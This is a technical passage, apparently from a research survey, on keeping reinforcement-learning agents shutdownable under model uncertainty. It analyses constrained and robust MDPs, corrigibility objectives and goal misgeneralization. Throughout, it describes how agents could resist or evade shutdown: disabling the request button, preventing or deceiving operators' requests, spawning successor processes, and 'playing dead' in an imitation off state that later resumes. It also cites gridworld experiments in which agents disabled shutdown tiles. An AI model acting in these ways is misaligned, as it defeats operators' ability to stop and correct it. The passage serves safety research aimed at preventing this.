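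The limit also applies to the share of all runs in which the agent ignores a request, so if requests arrive in only 0.5% of runs, the agent can ignore all of them and still meet a 1% limit. A wider ambiguity set helps if it includes a model in which requests arrive in 10% of runs, because the agent can then ignore at most one request in ten. An agent that gains from finishing its work will still ignore that many. The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed would also permit this. It gives the agent a violation budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states so that the worst-case expected budget never rises. A starting budget of 1% becomes a budget of 10% in the state where a request has arrived. A designer who wants the agent to ignore at most 1% of requests has to apply the limit again from the moment each request arrives.

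### Why the cost has to attach to the action

A limit on the probability that the agent is still running after someone presses the button can be impossible to meet. Suppose the limit, δ, is 1%, and the ambiguity set allows the button's circuit to fail 5% of the time. In a model where someone always presses the button and the circuit fails at that rate, the agent is still running in 5% of cases, whatever it does after the press. If it can't affect whether the press happens, no policy meets the limit.

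The outcome constraint is dangerous if the agent can affect whether someone presses the button. The probability of a failed shutdown is 0.05 times the probability of a press, so the agent can meet the 1% limit by keeping the probability of a press at or below 20%. The designer intended the constraint to protect shutdown, but it would then require the agent to interfere with shutdown.

The action constraint avoids this problem. If the circuit fails but the agent still receives the signal, it can comply by stopping work. If the signal never arrives, the flag doesn't change and the agent incurs no cost for a fault it could not detect. A policy that takes no task actions once the flag is set has a cost of 0 under every transition kernel, including kernels outside the ambiguity set. For δ = 0, the designer can remove task actions from the flagged states without using an optimization method.

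This guarantee depends on the flag's accuracy. Suppose a classifier sets the flag and misses 20% of typed messages that tell the agent to halt. The agent may then keep working after one in five of these messages while its recorded cost stays at 0, whatever the radius of the ambiguity set.

### Avoiding the request

An agent can satisfy the constraint by preventing requests, since it then has none to ignore. The constraint even gives it a reason to do so. In the earlier button example, an agent that could ignore a press would earn 1 by leaving the button alone, and would have no reason to give up 0.1 to disable it. If the agent must stop when someone presses the button, as in the original example, its worst-case plan is to disable the button.

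Experiments with simple agents show the same effect. In a gridworld test from *Corrigibility Transformation*, the agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time, but it could first press a button to disable the tile. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the tile in 62.5% of runs in one setting and 79.7% in another. In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit triggered a request to change their goal. Agents that could refuse the request picked 7.82 of these fruit on average, while agents that had to accept it avoided the request by leaving most of these fruit unpicked, averaging 0.33.

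Closing the loophole takes further costs, which apply even in runs where no request arrives:

- a cost for disabling, blocking or rerouting the channel that carries requests
- a cost for deceiving operators or hiding work from them so that they don't send a request
- a cost for starting other programs or agents that will carry on with the task after the agent stops

A list like this can always miss something. A designer could instead penalize any drop in the probability of a shutdown request, but this would also penalize good work, because an agent that writes good code receives fewer such requests.

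Nayebi measures whether the switch still works, meaning that an "off" command would lead to shutdown. The agent loses points when its action changes the predicted probability that the switch works. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every way of breaking the switch, but the measure doesn't cover persuading operators not to use it. Nayebi scores truthfulness separately, which covers lies but not every form of persuasion.

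A worst-case version of this measure can forbid harmless actions if the ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular. Suppose the switch can fail by itself with a probability of up to 5%, and an action may make it at most 1 percentage point less reliable than if the agent had done nothing. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose a 5% failure rate after a harmless edit and a 0% rate after doing nothing. The edit then counts as a loss of reliability of 5 percentage points, so the limit forbids it and every other task action. An s-rectangular set can require the same rate of spontaneous failure after both, which reduces the measured loss to 0.

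### Why penalties can fail

Interference costs depend on the transition kernel, so the designer can't always meet the limit by deleting actions. The usual approach is a Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty. The algorithm subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit, looks for the best policy, and then raises λ if that policy exceeds the limit or lowers it if the policy stays below the limit.

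In an ordinary constrained MDP, replacing the constraint with a suitably weighted penalty on cost gives the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. It holds because return and cost both depend linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state. With an ambiguity set, these frequencies differ between models, and the model with the lowest return may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, the coding agent's return might be lowest when a server keeps failing, while its cost is highest when operators send many requests.

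Ma and colleagues prove with a two-state example that strong duality can fail. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the first state and a safety credit of 1 for each step in the second. It can stay in the first state or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. It always goes back from the second state to the first. The return is lowest when the probability of success is 0.75, and the safety credit is lowest when it is 0.25.

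Ma and colleagues require a safety credit of 1, which no policy can reach, since the highest worst-case credit is about 0.22. But their formulas show the problem clearly if the requirement is 0.1, with γ = 0.5:

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case safety credit |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave | 2.00 | 0 |
| Try 42% of the time | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Always try | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement, but no penalty weight makes it the highest-scoring policy. Below a weight of about 2.45 the agent should never try to leave, and above it the agent should always try. At that weight these two policies tie with a score of 1.755, which is higher than any allowed policy can achieve. A penalty method may therefore alternate between a policy that violates the requirement and one that gives up too much return, although Ma and colleagues note that this gap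 does not rule out convergence for every such method.

The gap disappears if the agent can choose one of the extreme policies at random at the start of each run. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier proof by Zhang and coauthors that this randomization restores strong duality. Randomizing this way is poorly suited to shutdown, because an agent that ignores every request in 1% of its runs would meet a 1% limit.

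### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues' own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not use a price. It keeps a record of the best return so far among policies that meet the constraints, and repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's worst-case return and its worst-case value for each constraint.
2. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance, adjust it to improve that constraint and ignore the return.
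3. If it meets the constraints but its return is below the record by more than the tolerance, adjust it to raise the return.
4. If it passes both checks, save it and set the record to its return.

The published pseudocode doesn't update the policy in the last step, so a working version presumably also has to update it there to increase the return, as the older method CRPO does whenever a policy meets its constraints. Unlike CRPO, RRPO stores the best policy that met the constraints, which matters because policies tend to oscillate around the limit. In Ma and colleagues' small-scale tests, RRPO stayed within its limits better than non-robust CRPO when the environment changed.

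The guarantee weakens as the ambiguity set grows. After T rounds, the return can fall short of the best possible by the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√T and the other to c, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set for the same state and action. The bound on constraint violations has the same form. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. If the probability of a request can vary by 0.1 between models, c is at least 0.1, and the theorem can't guarantee a 1% limit unless the constant multiplying c is below 0.1. The first version of the paper omitted the c term, which Ma and colleagues added after public discussion of the proof exposed the mistake.

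The theorem also assumes that every policy has some minimum probability of visiting every state, even under its worst kernel. Ma and colleagues suggest starting training runs in random states to ensure this. Some runs would then have to start with a shutdown request already waiting, or the agent might get too little practice responding to one.

One ignored request can do more damage than many minor lapses, so a designer may want to limit the largest cost in a run instead of the total. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove that strong duality can fail with such a limit, even when the kernel is known. Their method minimizes the larger of two quantities, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit and its worst-case loss of reward divided by a number β. For rewards between −1 and 0, the best policy for this objective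 does at least as well as the best constrained policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, if β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, β has to be at least 10,000. The designer also has to subtract ε from the limit in advance, since an excess of 0.01 would double a 1% allowance.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods can't guarantee safety at every point during training. Their shield blocks unsafe choices from the start, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, it allows exactly the policies that meet the limit in every model. But the shield requires a finite description of everything relevant to safety, which is hard to write for an agent that reads arbitrary messages.

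### Safety values with fixed priorities

A designer can also build compliance into the objective. In Thorstad's restatement of a theorem from Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. A designer can therefore make the agent care about the tampering itself, or remove its preference for the button to stay unpressed.

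Nayebi makes the agent care about tampering, and gives a separate argument that ordinary reward will not do. In this argument, shutdown earns 0 forever, some catastrophes earn positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to receive more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. No single reward function with these features satisfies all five of the corrigibility criteria that Nayebi adapts from Soares and colleagues. The assumptions do much of the work, since a designer who recognized the catastrophes could give them negative reward. The result also doesn't rule out every objective that is a single number, because Nayebi's own objective is a weighted sum of five scores:

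- deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's decision, −1 for acting without asking or for shutting itself off
- switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works
- truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise
- low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals
- task usefulness: between −B and B

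The weights make the order of priority strict. With B = 1, they could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that acts without asking loses 20 points on deference. If its messages are true either way, it can gain at most 14 points elsewhere, with 7 from switch access, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task.

This comparison uses only the range of each score, so it holds for every transition kernel. In the one-step game, the agent therefore still defers under a worst case over models. The comparison also holds when the agent knows more than the person. In longer tasks, an agent may have options that damage the switch only slightly. Making the switch 10% less reliable would lower the switch-access score by 0.7 points, and a task gain of up to 2 points could outweigh that loss unless the low-impact score also fell enough to make up the difference.

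Learned scores create another problem because Nayebi's bound on the failure probability requires the learned objective to be accurate for every possible history, including those that occur only in deployment. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalization remain the main difficulty. The priorities protect deference from changes in the kernel, but they don't help if the deference score is wrong for a new kind of request.

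### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The corrigibility transformation approaches the problem from the opposite direction. Requiring the agent to accept requests gives it a reason to prevent them, so the designer first lets it refuse any request at no cost. Disabling the button is then a waste of effort. The designer next changes the reward so that the agent has no reason to refuse:

reward for an action = expected return if the agent takes it and refuses all requests, plus a bonus b if it accepts them

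The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it gives no weight to later rewards. It can still plan ahead because the expected return already includes the task's future value. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to cause one.

In the button example, leaving the button alone is worth 1 + b to an agent that accepts requests, and disabling it is worth 0.9 + b. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the transformed goal loses no performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that the environment responds to the agent's actions the same way whatever goal the agent has.

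The full gridworld test has two tiles that can shut the agent down. The agent should leave one alone because it sends requests through a designated channel, and should disable the other because it is not a designated channel. The table gives results from 64 training runs per method. The first figure in each cell is for the setting with both tiles active, and the second is for the setting with only the designated tile active.

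| Training method | Disabled the designated channel | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9% / 0% | 6.3% / 7.8% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 10.9% / 0% | 6.3% / 7.8% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 10.9% / 0% | 9.4% / 9.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 62.5% / 79.7% | 0% / 1.6% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3.1% / 0% | 89.1% / 92.2% |

The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so the transformed agents accepted nearly every request they received. The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. Agents given the large reward for shutdown rarely accepted, even though shutdown earned 128 and reaching the goal earned 32. All the agents had first practiced on examples that refused shutdown, and later training with the large reward apparently did not undo this. The test also used the same four environments as the training, so it provides no evidence about deployment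 shift.

In theory, part of the behavior survives a worst case over models. Accepting and refusing use the same estimate of expected return, so accepting is always better by b, however wrong the estimate is. Whether the agent leaves the button alone depends on the models. If refusal fails with probability f in the worst model, the agent disables the button when

f(p + ρ) > c

This is the same condition as for an inaccurate utility correction, with f in place of ε, so refusal has to be more reliable when the radius is larger or the button is easier to disable. The agent might still cut the cable as a side effect, because the transformation keeps whatever route the original goal favors.

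### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the agent's preference for a longer run. The agent can prefer one run to another only if both last for the same number of steps. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or pay one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected total |
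|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent with same-length preferences compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so this agent allows it.

Thornley derives this behavior in three steps:

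1. The agent has no preference between lotteries whose possible run lengths don't overlap.
2. A competent agent does not pay to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Someone with no preference among ice cream flavors, for example, would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavor.
3. The agent therefore never pays to change how long its run is likely to last. If resisting shutdown is worse for at least one possible length and better for none, it does not resist.

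Uncertainty about when shutdown will happen doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. But the argument requires every length that is possible under one choice to be possible under the other. Thornley defends this by arguing that a competent agent never rules a length out completely. An ambiguity set with a radius of 0.1 can break this condition, because an adversary could choose a model in which late shutdown is impossible if the agent allows shutdown. An agent that planned with this model would have no preference between the two choices and might resist by chance. The designer can avoid this by keeping the probability of every length above a positive minimum in every model in the set.

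Resisting also has to lower the agent's worst-case outcome. Suppose resisting now uses up only half a paperclip, and the machine that makes the first paperclip may jam unless the agent rewires it. Rewiring it also disables the off switch. Resisting guarantees 0.5 paperclips if shutdown is early and 2.5 if it is late. Allowing shutdown guarantees only 0 and 2, so an agent that compares worst cases for each length rewires the machine.

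*Corrigibility Transformation* criticizes same-length preferences because they can reduce performance and make an agent act as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny. An agent with a 0.1% chance of continuing might spend its last step preparing for work it will almost certainly never do. *Towards shutdownable agents* addresses how to train agents to have these preferences.

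Neither same-length preferences nor the corrigibility transformation rules out tampering that has no downside for the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* recommends building the channel for requests so that disrupting it always has at least a small downside for the agent. With an ambiguity set, disruption must have that downside in every model.

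## How far can the environment change before an agent stops accepting shutdown?

A designer can write a requirement to comply into an agent's objective, but a trained agent may learn a different objective that fits its training equally well. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the set of such objectives, the training-compatible goal set, as all reward functions under which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training.

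Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When testers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

### A new situation with a choice to shut down

Suppose an agent arrives in a state that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down for a single final reward. The other actions lead to more new states, some of which the agent can revisit indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, that γ is high, and that the agent cannot get back to any state from training. They then argue as follows:

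1. Take any goal in the training-compatible set that makes shutting down optimal here.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the states the agent can revisit.
3. The new goal is still in the set, because it differs from the old one only in states that training never included.
4. Under the new goal the agent avoids shutdown, because it can now collect the larger reward many times.
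5. If there are n states to swap with, each goal that favors shutdown gives n different goals that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose shutdown is worth 10, and an agent that keeps working can return every second step to a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is about 5.3, so working is worth about 5.3 and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and working is worth about 53. With nine such states, avoiding shutdown is worth more under at least 90% of the goals.

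Step 3 also requires that the agent could not reach the new states during training, for example because nobody ever typed a stop message. Otherwise, a larger reward in those states might have changed the agent's best action during training, in which case the new goal would not fit the training record.

Krakovna and Kramar turn the share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. Thorstad rejects this assumption. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time can steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. If each option were equally likely, the chance of walking away would fall as the list of bad options grew, even for someone who has long left other people's property alone. Thorstad argues that current models learn general features such as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely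 to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honor some shutdown requests may honor unfamiliar ones, especially if they are urgent and well justified.

If the coding agent's state records that a typed stop message has arrived, every later state is new, even one where the agent edits the same file as before. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, the reward for editing that file after the message is then unrelated to anything the agent learned about editing files or about stopping when someone presses a button.

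The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad's companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramar build on. It replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same kind of counting implies that most goals favor going there. A sophisticated agent would probably see little difference between Dreamland and being off. If so, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

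These objections undermine the n/(n + 1) figure as a forecast. They don't show that training excludes goals that lead agents to avoid shutdown, and many such goals are compatible with a perfect training record. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety, but denies that the theorem is evidence for this. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents learn such goals.

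### Measuring the distance between two environments

Krakovna and Kramar consider a deployment that shares no states with training. Gunter and colleagues consider one that differs only slightly from training, with the agent's reward function known. They measure the difference with the bisimulation distance.

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. The distance turns this yes-or-no test into a number:

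d(s, t) = max over a of { (1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }

The first term compares immediate rewards. In the second, W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, and d itself gives the cost of moving probability from one state to another. The definition is circular, but it has exactly one solution, for the same reason as the robust Bellman equation. (Gunter and colleagues also allow other weights.)

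Suppose γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. An off state gives a reward of 0 at every step, and an idle state gives 0.1 at every step. The distance between them satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9d, so d is 0.1. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that states at a small distance lead to similar rewards and futures, however different they look. A button press and a typed message are at distance 0 if both lead to the same rewards and futures.

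Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that the distance equals the value of a worst-case planning problem, specifically an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP whose states are pairs of ordinary states. The agent picks actions to maximize the measured difference between the two states in a pair, while the adversary picks the transport plan that minimizes it.

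Gunter and colleagues define the distance between two environments by matching each state in either one with its closest counterpart in the other, then taking the largest gap between matched states. The environments can have different numbers of states, so a ball defined by this distance, unlike the ambiguity sets in earlier sections, can include environments with states that the training model lacks.

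The calculation requires a lot of computation. When the two environments are the same size, doubling the number of states in both multiplies the worst-case running time by slightly more than 32. In Pérez's tests on a small grid game, the fastest method took about 12 seconds with 25 states and about five minutes with 100. With 400 states, every method ran out of memory or reached the two-hour limit.

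### When near-optimal agents still shut down

Gunter and colleagues let the designer choose a group of "safe" states that the agent can't leave, such as states where it has switched itself off or handed control to people for the rest of the run. A policy is ε-optimal if its return from every state is less than ε below the best possible.

Their Theorem 5.7 assumes an environment in which every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N expected steps from any starting state. Then, for some δ between 0 and 1, every ε/2-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N + 1 expected steps in any environment less than δ away from the original. The new environment's safe states must also be isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them.

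The proof has four main steps:

1. Merge bisimilar states in the original environment, which doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown.
2. Choose δ small enough that every state in the new environment has one clear counterpart in the original.
3. Carry the policy over to the original environment. As *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recalls, the bisimulation distance limits the difference between two states' optimal values. A policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment is therefore within ε of optimal in the original, so it reaches a safe state there within N expected steps.
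4. Compare the transition probabilities. Moving a probability of p between states at least √δ apart costs at least p√δ. The total cost is below about δ, so p is below about √δ. If δ is small enough, changes of this size add at most one step to the expected time.

The permitted change may be extremely small, as Gunter and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent reaches the off state with probability 0.01 at each step, so that it takes 100 steps on average (N = 100). For the expected time to stay below 101 steps, that probability can fall by only about 0.0001. If the proof limits changes in probability to √δ, then δ must be about 0.00000001. The real tolerance could be larger, but the theorem gives no formula for it.

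The theorem also applies only if every near-optimal policy shuts down within N expected steps from every state, whether or not anyone has asked it to. This condition suits an agent that does a short job and switches itself off. A coding agent that works until someone stops it meets the condition only if, in the model, stop requests are frequent enough and ignoring them is penalized heavily enough that all near-optimal policies end in shutdown.

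The theorem also requires the policy to be ε-optimal from every state, which is demanding. A policy that ignores rare shutdown requests can still come close to the best average return, but it fails this requirement if ignoring a waiting request loses more than ε.

Reaching a safe state eventually is also a weak form of safety, because it doesn't require the agent to comply with shutdown. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still count as safe if it stops later. Any environment can meet the definition after a small change that gives every action a 1/N chance of shutting the agent down. If N is a million, the agent could do a great deal of harm before it shuts down.

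### Playing dead

The isolation condition excludes states that are nearly identical to shutdown but have an exit. Gunter and colleagues show that the theorem is false without it. They start with an environment that has one off state, where the agent earns nothing and stays forever, and then change it as follows:

1. They add an imitation of the off state, in which the agent stays put with probability 1 − δ at each step.
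2. One action in the imitation earns a reward of δ and leads, with probability δ, to a state from which the agent can earn more. (This δ is a leak rate, separate from the radius in the theorem.)
3. They redirect every transition that used to lead to the off state, so that it leads to the imitation.

An agent that takes this action at every step waits 1/δ steps on average before it leaves. With δ = 0.001, it appears to be off for about 1,000 steps and then resumes. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behavior seen in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

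The imitation is close to the real off state under the bisimulation distance. If no two states are more than 1 apart, the formula gives

d ≤ (1 − γ)δ + γ[(1 − δ)d + δ], and therefore d ≤ δ / (1 − γ + γδ)

For δ = 0.001, this is about 0.01 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.09 when γ = 0.99. The other states change by no more than this, because their only difference is that they lead to the imitation. A smaller leak brings the environments closer together. With δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, the distance is at most 0.001, and the agent waits 100,000 steps on average. For any radius above 0, a small enough leak keeps the changed environment inside the ball.

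A small ball can contain this environment because the distance discounts the future. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. The bound of 0.09 is close to the chance that the agent leaves within the first 100 steps, which is roughly the effective horizon for this discount factor. Later events barely affect the distance, but they determine whether the agent stays off.

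Even an agent that isn't deceptive and never tried to leave would count as unsafe in this construction, because once every route leads to the imitation off state, no policy can reach the real one. The coding agent could be in this position if operators suspended its process on a server that occasionally reboots and restarts everything that was running.

An agent's preferences matter more if both the real off state and the imitation are available. Suppose δ = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and the state beyond the exit is worth 1. The imitation is then worth about 0.019 and the real off state 0, so an optimal agent chooses the imitation. A near-optimal agent might choose either, because the difference is so small.

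Removing the discount makes the imitation easy to distinguish from being off. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies an undiscounted distance for systems without choices, such as an environment once the agent's policy is fixed. It compares a state that loops forever with one that moves to a visibly different state with probability ε at each step. The distance is 0 when ε is 0 and 1, its maximum, for any larger ε. Under this distance, a small ball around the off state would therefore exclude the imitation.

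The jump matters in practice because developers only have estimates of most probabilities. If the true leak were one in a billion, deployment would be at the maximum distance from a model with no leak, and ordinary testing would not reveal whether the leak existed. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves exactly when such jumps can occur and gives an efficient algorithm for finding them. For two states that look equivalent, the distance is stable only if their futures can be paired so that both end up in the very same state with probability 1. Two separate states that each loop forever fail this test. A designer who treats a suspended process and a powered-down machine as the same "off" state could use this test to discover that doing so is unsafe.

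### A fixed policy with slightly different inputs

The first theorem doesn't fit language models well, because nobody can write down the reward function they optimize or show that the models are close to optimal for it. Gunter and colleagues therefore prove another result, which covers a policy that stays fixed while its environment changes.

Each state contains an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the model's input at one of its internal layers. It can also contain facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens (pieces of text) that the model can produce. Rewording a prompt moves a state to a nearby point in the embedding space, and a change in the outside world alters the transition probabilities. The total size of the change is

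Δ = ½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities)

Here |S| is the number of states and b limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state falls by less than BΔ, where

B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

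The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 if the agent tends to stay in those states for a long time. The probability of shutdown can jump upward after a tiny change to the environment, such as a new exit to the off state, but it can only fall gradually.

With this approach, developers can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the model many times, without listing every state or computing a bisimulation distance. The approach also allows for a small chance of failure. The playing-dead environment counts as a large change under it, because redirecting a transition from the off state to an imitation of it moves all of the transition's probability.

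The bound is useful only for very small changes, though. With one safe state and λ = 0.99, B is 10,100. To keep the probability of shutdown from falling by more than one percentage point, Δ has to be below about one in a million. If there are 1,000 states and b is 1, the embeddings can move by a total of only about two billionths, even if no transition probabilities change. The bound also applies only below a threshold that the theorem does not specify.

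The problem may get worse as models become more capable. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at telling tests from deployment (evaluation awareness), which would move the embeddings of test and deployment inputs further apart. But developers can measure this separation directly and find out when their test inputs no longer resemble deployment.

### What the adversary has to build

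These results show that worst-case training has to cover more than a wide range of transition probabilities. An adversary that only adjusts probabilities among familiar states never puts the agent in the new situation that Krakovna and Kramar describe. The adversary also has to be able to create states with new kinds of request, new points at which the agent could stop and new ways for it to continue.

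When training makes the agent shut down in a new situation, the training-compatible set loses the goals that would have led the agent to avoid shutdown there. Whether it also loses goals that would lead the agent to avoid shutdown elsewhere depends on who is right in the dispute with Thorstad. If rewards in different states are unrelated, the adversary has to cover almost every situation that could arise in deployment, but a varied sample may be enough if agents learn general features of shutdown requests.

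The adversary also has to create imitation off states, which look like shutdown but let the agent leave. An ordinary worst-case adversary has no incentive to do this because it minimizes the agent's return. When being off is worth 0 and working is worth more, an exit from the off state raises that return, so the adversary keeps shutdown permanent even if its ambiguity set allows an exit. The agent can then train against the worst model in a large set without ever encountering an imitation off state.

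One remedy is to have the adversary maximize the chance that the agent works after a request, using the undiscounted cost from the previous section. An agent that waits 1,000 steps and then resumes its task would incur the full cost of 1. The environments should also leave the agent some way to comply, either by offering a real off state alongside the imitation or by letting the agent decline to use the exit. If every route leads to an imitation that wakes the agent and forces it to work, training can't teach it which route to choose.

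An adversary or developer who can only watch the agent needs a long time to tell a real off state from an imitation. At a leak rate of 0.001 per step, an agent that keeps trying the exit still hasn't escaped after 100 steps in about 90% of runs, and it takes about 3,000 steps for 95% of runs to show an escape. If training ends each run as soon as the agent appears to be off, it will never record an escape. Longer runs can rule out leaks above a given rate, but no finite run can show that the rate is exactly 0. To show that, developers have to inspect the shutdown mechanism, including scheduled restarts and copies of the agent running elsewhere.

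## Can adversarially chosen training environments teach the intended response to a shutdown request?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. A little variety in training can prevent this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the CoinRun experiment, found that the failure became less common as more training levels had randomly placed coins, and that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to prevent it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

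Those experimenters knew what variety was missing, but developers often don't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study whether an adversary can find the missing variety by searching for environments where the agent's regret is high.

### Levels that separate two goals

A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with particular walls and a piece of cheese in a particular place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a true goal, which training rewards, with a proxy goal, which it doesn't. Their definitions depend on how the two goals relate in each level:

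- A level is non-separating if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level can't discourage the proxy goal.
- A level is separating if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. (The paper's own word is "distinguishing".)

Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

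### What average-return training permits

Domain randomization draws training levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the agent's average return. Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If α is at most ε, training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

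The proof constructs this policy:

1. Let the policy pursue the proxy goal in every level. Where a level is separating, choose a version that does badly on the true goal.
2. In non-separating levels, the policy is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
3. In separating levels, it loses at most 1. These levels are a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
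4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

If α and ε are both 1%, β is 90%, and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on what is easy for the agent to learn. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the proxy goal is to reach a dish and the true goal is to reach the cheese. The agent's input normally repeats the dish's position six times. When the input included that position only once, domain randomization was fairly robust even with few separating levels.

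Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that had learned to reach objects of a given color and shape. The agents chose between pairs of objects in mazes unlike those in training. Their choices were fairly consistent, since a simple ranking of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than color did.

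### Why minimax regret rules it out

Theorem 2 covers any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Such a policy is within ε of the best average return in every deployment that draws its levels from the training set of levels, however different the proportions are. The argument is short:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them. The smallest achievable value of the largest regret is therefore 0.
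2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret over any mix of levels is then also at most ε.

The policy from Theorem 1 fails this test because its regret exceeds C in each separating level, and an adversary can choose one of those levels every time, however rare they are. If the adversary is imperfect but always finds levels with an average regret within η of the highest possible, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η.

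Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return for every mix of levels must be an approximate minimax-regret policy. Any other training method that achieved this robustness would therefore have to find such a policy.

### Three gridworlds

The experiments use mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, with a mouse as the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the trained agents on levels that were nearly all separating. They compared three training methods:

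- Domain randomization trains on a fresh batch of levels from the fixed distribution each time.
- PLR⊥ (robust prioritized level replay) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the buffer.
- ACCEL works the same way but also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-separating level into a separating one.

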